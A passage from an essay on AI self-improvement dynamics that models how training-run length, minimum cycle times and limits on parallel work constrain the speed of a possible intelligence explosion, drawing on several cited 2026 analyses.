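A three-month run delays each improvement by at least three months, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of improvements per year, because researchers can keep working while a model trains. If people made all the discoveries, longer training would mostly delay progress rather than slow it. In a retraining loop, though, the next round of discoveries depends on the new model, so the delay also slows progress.

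Overlapping runs can reduce the delay only in some cases. Suppose a lab can train a model in 30 days with all its chips, and the run is chip-limited. An improvement waits an average of 15 days for the next run to start and 30 days for it to finish, or 45 days in total. If the lab starts a run every 30 days on a third of its chips, each run takes 90 days and the average total wait rises to 105 days. The lab still gets a new model every 30 days, but each uses older methods.

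Overlapping works better for a step-limited lab. Suppose it has three times as many chips as one run can use, and a run takes 30 days. Starting a new run every 10 days cuts the average wait from 45 days to 35 and triples the number of new models. But overlapping can't cut the wait below the 30 days that a run takes.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models this kind of delay mathematically. The delay, τ, is the time from an improvement in AI until the better AI makes research more productive, including training, testing and deployment. The model also has a reproduction number, R, similar to the one for an infectious disease. R measures how much a small gain in capability helps later research relative to how much harder further progress becomes. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

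The delay does not appear in R, so long training runs cannot determine whether progress feeds on itself. They only affect how quickly it does so. A small extra gain grows at a rate λ that satisfies

> λ + vσ = vσ × R × e^(−λτ)

Here *v* is the speed of progress and σ is how quickly progress gets harder as capability rises, so *vσ* measures how fast research uses up the easier improvements. The table gives the equation's solutions for R = 2 as continuous growth rates per year.

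| Pace of research (*vσ*) | No delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 per year | 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 8.3 | 2.8 |

Making research ten times as fast makes the gain grow ten times as fast if there is no delay, but only about three times as fast with a three-month delay. The last row follows from Burtsev's result that the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, so the gain can multiply by R at most once per delay. With R = 2 and a three-month delay, it can double at most four times a year, however many AI researchers the lab has.

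In the equation's results, training time matters little while research is slow and becomes the main limit once research is fast. The equation describes small changes around an existing trend, so these results do not forecast total capability.

Other models leave this delay out. In the basic model from Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends on current algorithms and training computation, so better algorithms raise it immediately. Chan and colleagues also ignore training time when they estimate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold about 17 months after full automation. In their calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the third takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes 15 days. From the third doubling on, a lab with three-month training runs would be releasing models built with methods less than half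 as efficient as the latest ones.

### A minimum time for each cycle

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the generation time. He proves that if the generation time has any fixed minimum, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each generation improves.

For example, suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 100 days, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into 200 days. If no generation can take less than 10 days, the first four take about 188 days, and capability then doubles every 10 days. The growth rate stops rising, but capability still doubles more than 36 times a year.

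Ord thinks training time would eventually reach a minimum, so growth would accelerate while the retraining cycle was getting shorter and then settle into a very fast exponential. Growth would later level off as AI approached some limit on capability. But he also points out that growth can keep accelerating with a fixed generation time if each generation improves capability by a larger factor than the last.

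Forethought's 2026 article argues that a shortage of human-made data might make every stage of an explosion take, say, 50% longer, but each stage could still be shorter than the one before. A minimum training time differs from a proportional delay like this because it can be negligible at first and then account for nearly the whole cycle.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) applies a similar argument to experiments. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but the steps within each experiment still have to run one after another. Making an experiment smaller reduces the number of steps much less than the amount of computation, although each step can take less time with a smaller model.

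Trammell also accounts for the difficulty of coordinating a huge number of AI researchers. An explosion happens at full speed if the technology for working in parallel improves as fast as the supply of research effort, and more slowly if it lags somewhat. If it lags too far, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it keep rising. He considers which of these will happen an empirical question that almost nobody has studied.

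These limits are a problem for the fastest forecasts. In *State of play of AI progress*, published by Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress eventually becomes 100 times as fast. He emphasizes that this speedup includes training time. At that speed, a year of ordinary progress would take less than four days, slightly less time than the training run in the worked example takes on a million chips.

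### Improvements that don't need a new base model

An AI system can also improve without a new pretraining run. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. His spreadsheet with retraining leaves these out, so it may overstate the delay. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The three Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining loss but rising capability scores, which is evidence that this can work for several releases.

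Reducing the compute needed to run a model would be especially useful in a self-improvement loop, because the lab could immediately run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, though part of the drop came from better hardware.

It isn't clear how far a lab could get this way. Ord notes that some of these loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that gives it tools and instructions. But he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. If he is right, a lab could progress rapidly between training runs and still need a new base model to continue. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much training runs would hold back progress, and propose that governments consider requiring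 AI companies to report on it. Ord suggests that labs report their generation times separately for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.
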